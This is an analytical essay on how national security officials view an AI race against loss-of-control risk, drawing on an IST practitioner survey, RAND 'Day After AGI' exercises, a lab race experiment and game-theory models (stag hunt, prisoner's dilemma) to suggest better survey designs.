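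In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners, who are much closer to AI policy than the general public. The researchers wanted to know how practitioners weigh the danger that very capable AI might escape control against what it could offer. They took as their model the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go on.

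Most respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they would personally accept. They would not prioritize developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, and they leaned towards caution when asked to balance speed against safety. These findings come from the foreword by Philip Reiner, who heads the institute, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had said he would hesitate to put AI into nuclear command and control.

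These answers are more direct than anything in the official strategies, but a person can find a risk unacceptable and still not want their country to be the only one to stop. In the worked example, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once it carries a 10% risk of disaster, so a government might call any higher figure unacceptable. If racing alone carried a 20% risk, the government would still rather join a race than lose one until the risk of a joint race passed about 38%. Practitioners whose risk estimates fall between those two thresholds could give all the cautious answers in the survey and still advise a president to keep up with China.

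Shanahan and Reiner also describe a gap between what these practitioners believe and what their institutions do. A stag hunt would produce such a gap, because people who fear a race may see no safe way to leave it by themselves. A simpler explanation would be that the practitioners who worry have less influence than the officials who don't.

The respondents disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered, and about what form it would take. This is a serious problem for an agreement that requires developers to stop when danger appears. The respondents agreed that the government lacks independent capacity to test AI systems. They also named speed of response as the largest gap in defending against AI threats, so their caution about building powerful systems does not extend to deploying defences.

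The survey is weaker evidence about the American government as a whole. Even a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a bare majority in the survey could be a minority among practitioners. A larger sample reduces chance errors but not bias from who agrees to take part, though Shanahan and Reiner write that they chose the sample size to avoid bias in either direction. The think tank ran the survey with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. People who already worried about AI may have been more willing to answer, though the think tank's policy is that its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

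### Advising an imaginary president

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and recommend a response to a development in frontier AI. They have to agree on the recommendation as a group, whereas surveys collect individual views. Each scenario is an acute crisis and also a sign of larger changes ahead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on a scenario called Two Moonshots, describes a version in which someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion.

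Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 two-hour sessions in a year, each using one of nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 hours of play across all participants, which works out to about 13 people per session. The participants included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, so not all of them had advised a government. The website of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now lists the total as hundreds of simulations.

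The exercises produce fewer decisions than they have participants. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four sessions of the Robot Insurgency scenario. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, had 119 participants, including senior government officials, across ten exercises. The committee in each exercise makes one recommendation, which a forceful chair can shape, so the ten exercises provide roughly ten observations.

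The scenario also determines much of what we can learn from a recommendation. Shenk and colleagues' players faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Officials who demanded strict controls in that exercise would be responding to misuse of AI, and they might still want American developers to go faster. Players also have to accept the danger that the organisers have written into the scenario. If it begins with an AI system out of control, the players' alarm doesn't show that they expected this before the exercise. An exercise is therefore a good way to learn what officials would do if they believed in a disaster, but a poor way to measure how likely they think one is.

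To identify the game, organisers would have to vary the rival's behaviour. A committee that recommends racing against a China that is already racing has made the choice that all three games predict. Running the same scenario in three versions, with different groups of officials, would separate them:

| Game | China races | China verifiably holds back, with no agreement | China offers an enforceable agreement |
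|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Accept |
| Stag hunt | Race | Hold back | Accept |
| Deadlock | Race | Race | Refuse |

The middle version matters most because it is the hardest to observe in real life. Neither the United States nor China has yet seen the other stop, so neither has had to show how it would respond. The organisers of an exercise can test this by writing into the briefing that the rival has stopped.

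Governments outside the race have also held exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, is based on a full day of discussion in spring 2025 with people from government, academia and business. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the event, and the government's foresight unit helped run two of the groups. A day is not much of officials' time, but it is more than signing a summit declaration takes. It indicates that people near the centre of the Canadian government considered the subject worth preparing for, whatever they thought about the pace of American or Chinese AI.

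### A laboratory race between strangers

Laboratory experiments can repeat a race many times under fixed rules, but their players have never run anything like a national AI programme. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online, 44% of them from South Africa and 11% from Poland. They were not officials, and they played the part of companies.

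In each round, each player in a pair chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were tied.

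A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player who came second kept the points from each round and faced no such risk.

The three versions are quite different games. The table gives the average payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round:

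| Maximum risk | Unsafe against safe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt |

Real players could switch between safe and unsafe choices during the race, which complicates this comparison. At a maximum risk of 60%, for example, the researchers' model favours starting unsafely and then copying the opponent. Still, two players who fully trusted each other could do very well by staying safe in the 60% and 90% versions, but people often chose the unsafe option even at 90%.

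A player who was level in the race and had just made a safe choice had nearly twice the odds of making an unsafe choice next if the opponent had just made one. People in a stag hunt would behave this way, but simple retaliation would produce much the same pattern.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result was barely significant, and only when the analysis controlled for how players had started. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimate was that a larger lead slightly raised those odds. The researchers looked for these patterns after neither of their planned hypotheses had held up, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

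The setback in the experiment also hurts only the winner, whereas runaway AI could hurt both countries. Players have no reason to fear an opponent's recklessness except that it could make them lose, so the experiment leaves out the main reason a government might want its rival to be careful.

Asking a language model to play a defence minister would be a poor substitute for asking a real one, though replacing the players with models would be cheaper still. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same race and found that a model could recite the rules correctly and still lose track of the score or miscalculate its expected payoff. Supplying the correct arithmetic or changing the answer format could alter what a model did later, even though the rules were the same.

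### Four outcomes for officials to rank

Plous asked senators how they valued each outcome for both sides. The results that Shanahan and Reiner highlight do not include such a ranking for AI, and a RAND committee recommends a response to one crisis. What officials would want if the rival held back therefore remains largely a matter of inference from their speeches and actions. A survey could ask them to rank four outcomes:

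1. Both countries hold back.
2. Our country races and the rival holds back.
3. Both countries race.
4. The rival races and our country holds back.

Officials would rank these outcomes for their own country, then as they think the rival's leaders would. Those who put the first outcome at the top and expect the rival to do the same have stag hunt preferences and a fairly hopeful view of the other side. If they instead expect the rival to prefer racing alone, their answers meet half the conditions for a perceptual dilemma. Evidence for the other half has to come from the rival's officials, because an American who says Chinese leaders prefer to race alone may be right.

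That makes Chinese respondents essential and probably very hard to get. Plous used stand-ins for the Soviet elite, but stand-ins can only guess at the elite's preferences and may share the errors of the people who chose them. Retired officials who still talk to their successors would be better than outside experts, though they have less to lose than serving officials by favouring restraint.

The questionnaire would have to define "hold back" carefully. An official in Beijing could rank a slowdown that preserves the American lead as the worst outcome and one that begins after China has caught up as the best. Asking about both would show how much officials' refusal to slow down comes from the terms and how much from a lack of fear about the race. Giving half the officials the outcomes in reverse order would show whether the order was affecting their answers.

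Ratings would be more useful than a ranking because they show how confident an official must be that the rival will hold back before doing the same. Suppose an official scores joint restraint at 8 out of 10, racing alone at 6, a joint race at 3 and holding back alone at 0. Restraint is then 2 points better than racing if the rival holds back and 3 points worse if the rival races, so this official should hold back only if the chance that the rival will do so is above 60%. Researchers could also ask how likely the official thinks that is, use the answer to predict what the official would advise, and test the prediction in an exercise with the same people.

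The answers would also affect what negotiators should seek in an agreement. If officials scored racing alone above joint restraint, the agreement would need a commitment strong enough to reverse that preference. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could do so when survival is at stake. Officials with the scores in the example already prefer joint restraint, and would need only better reasons to expect restraint from the other side.
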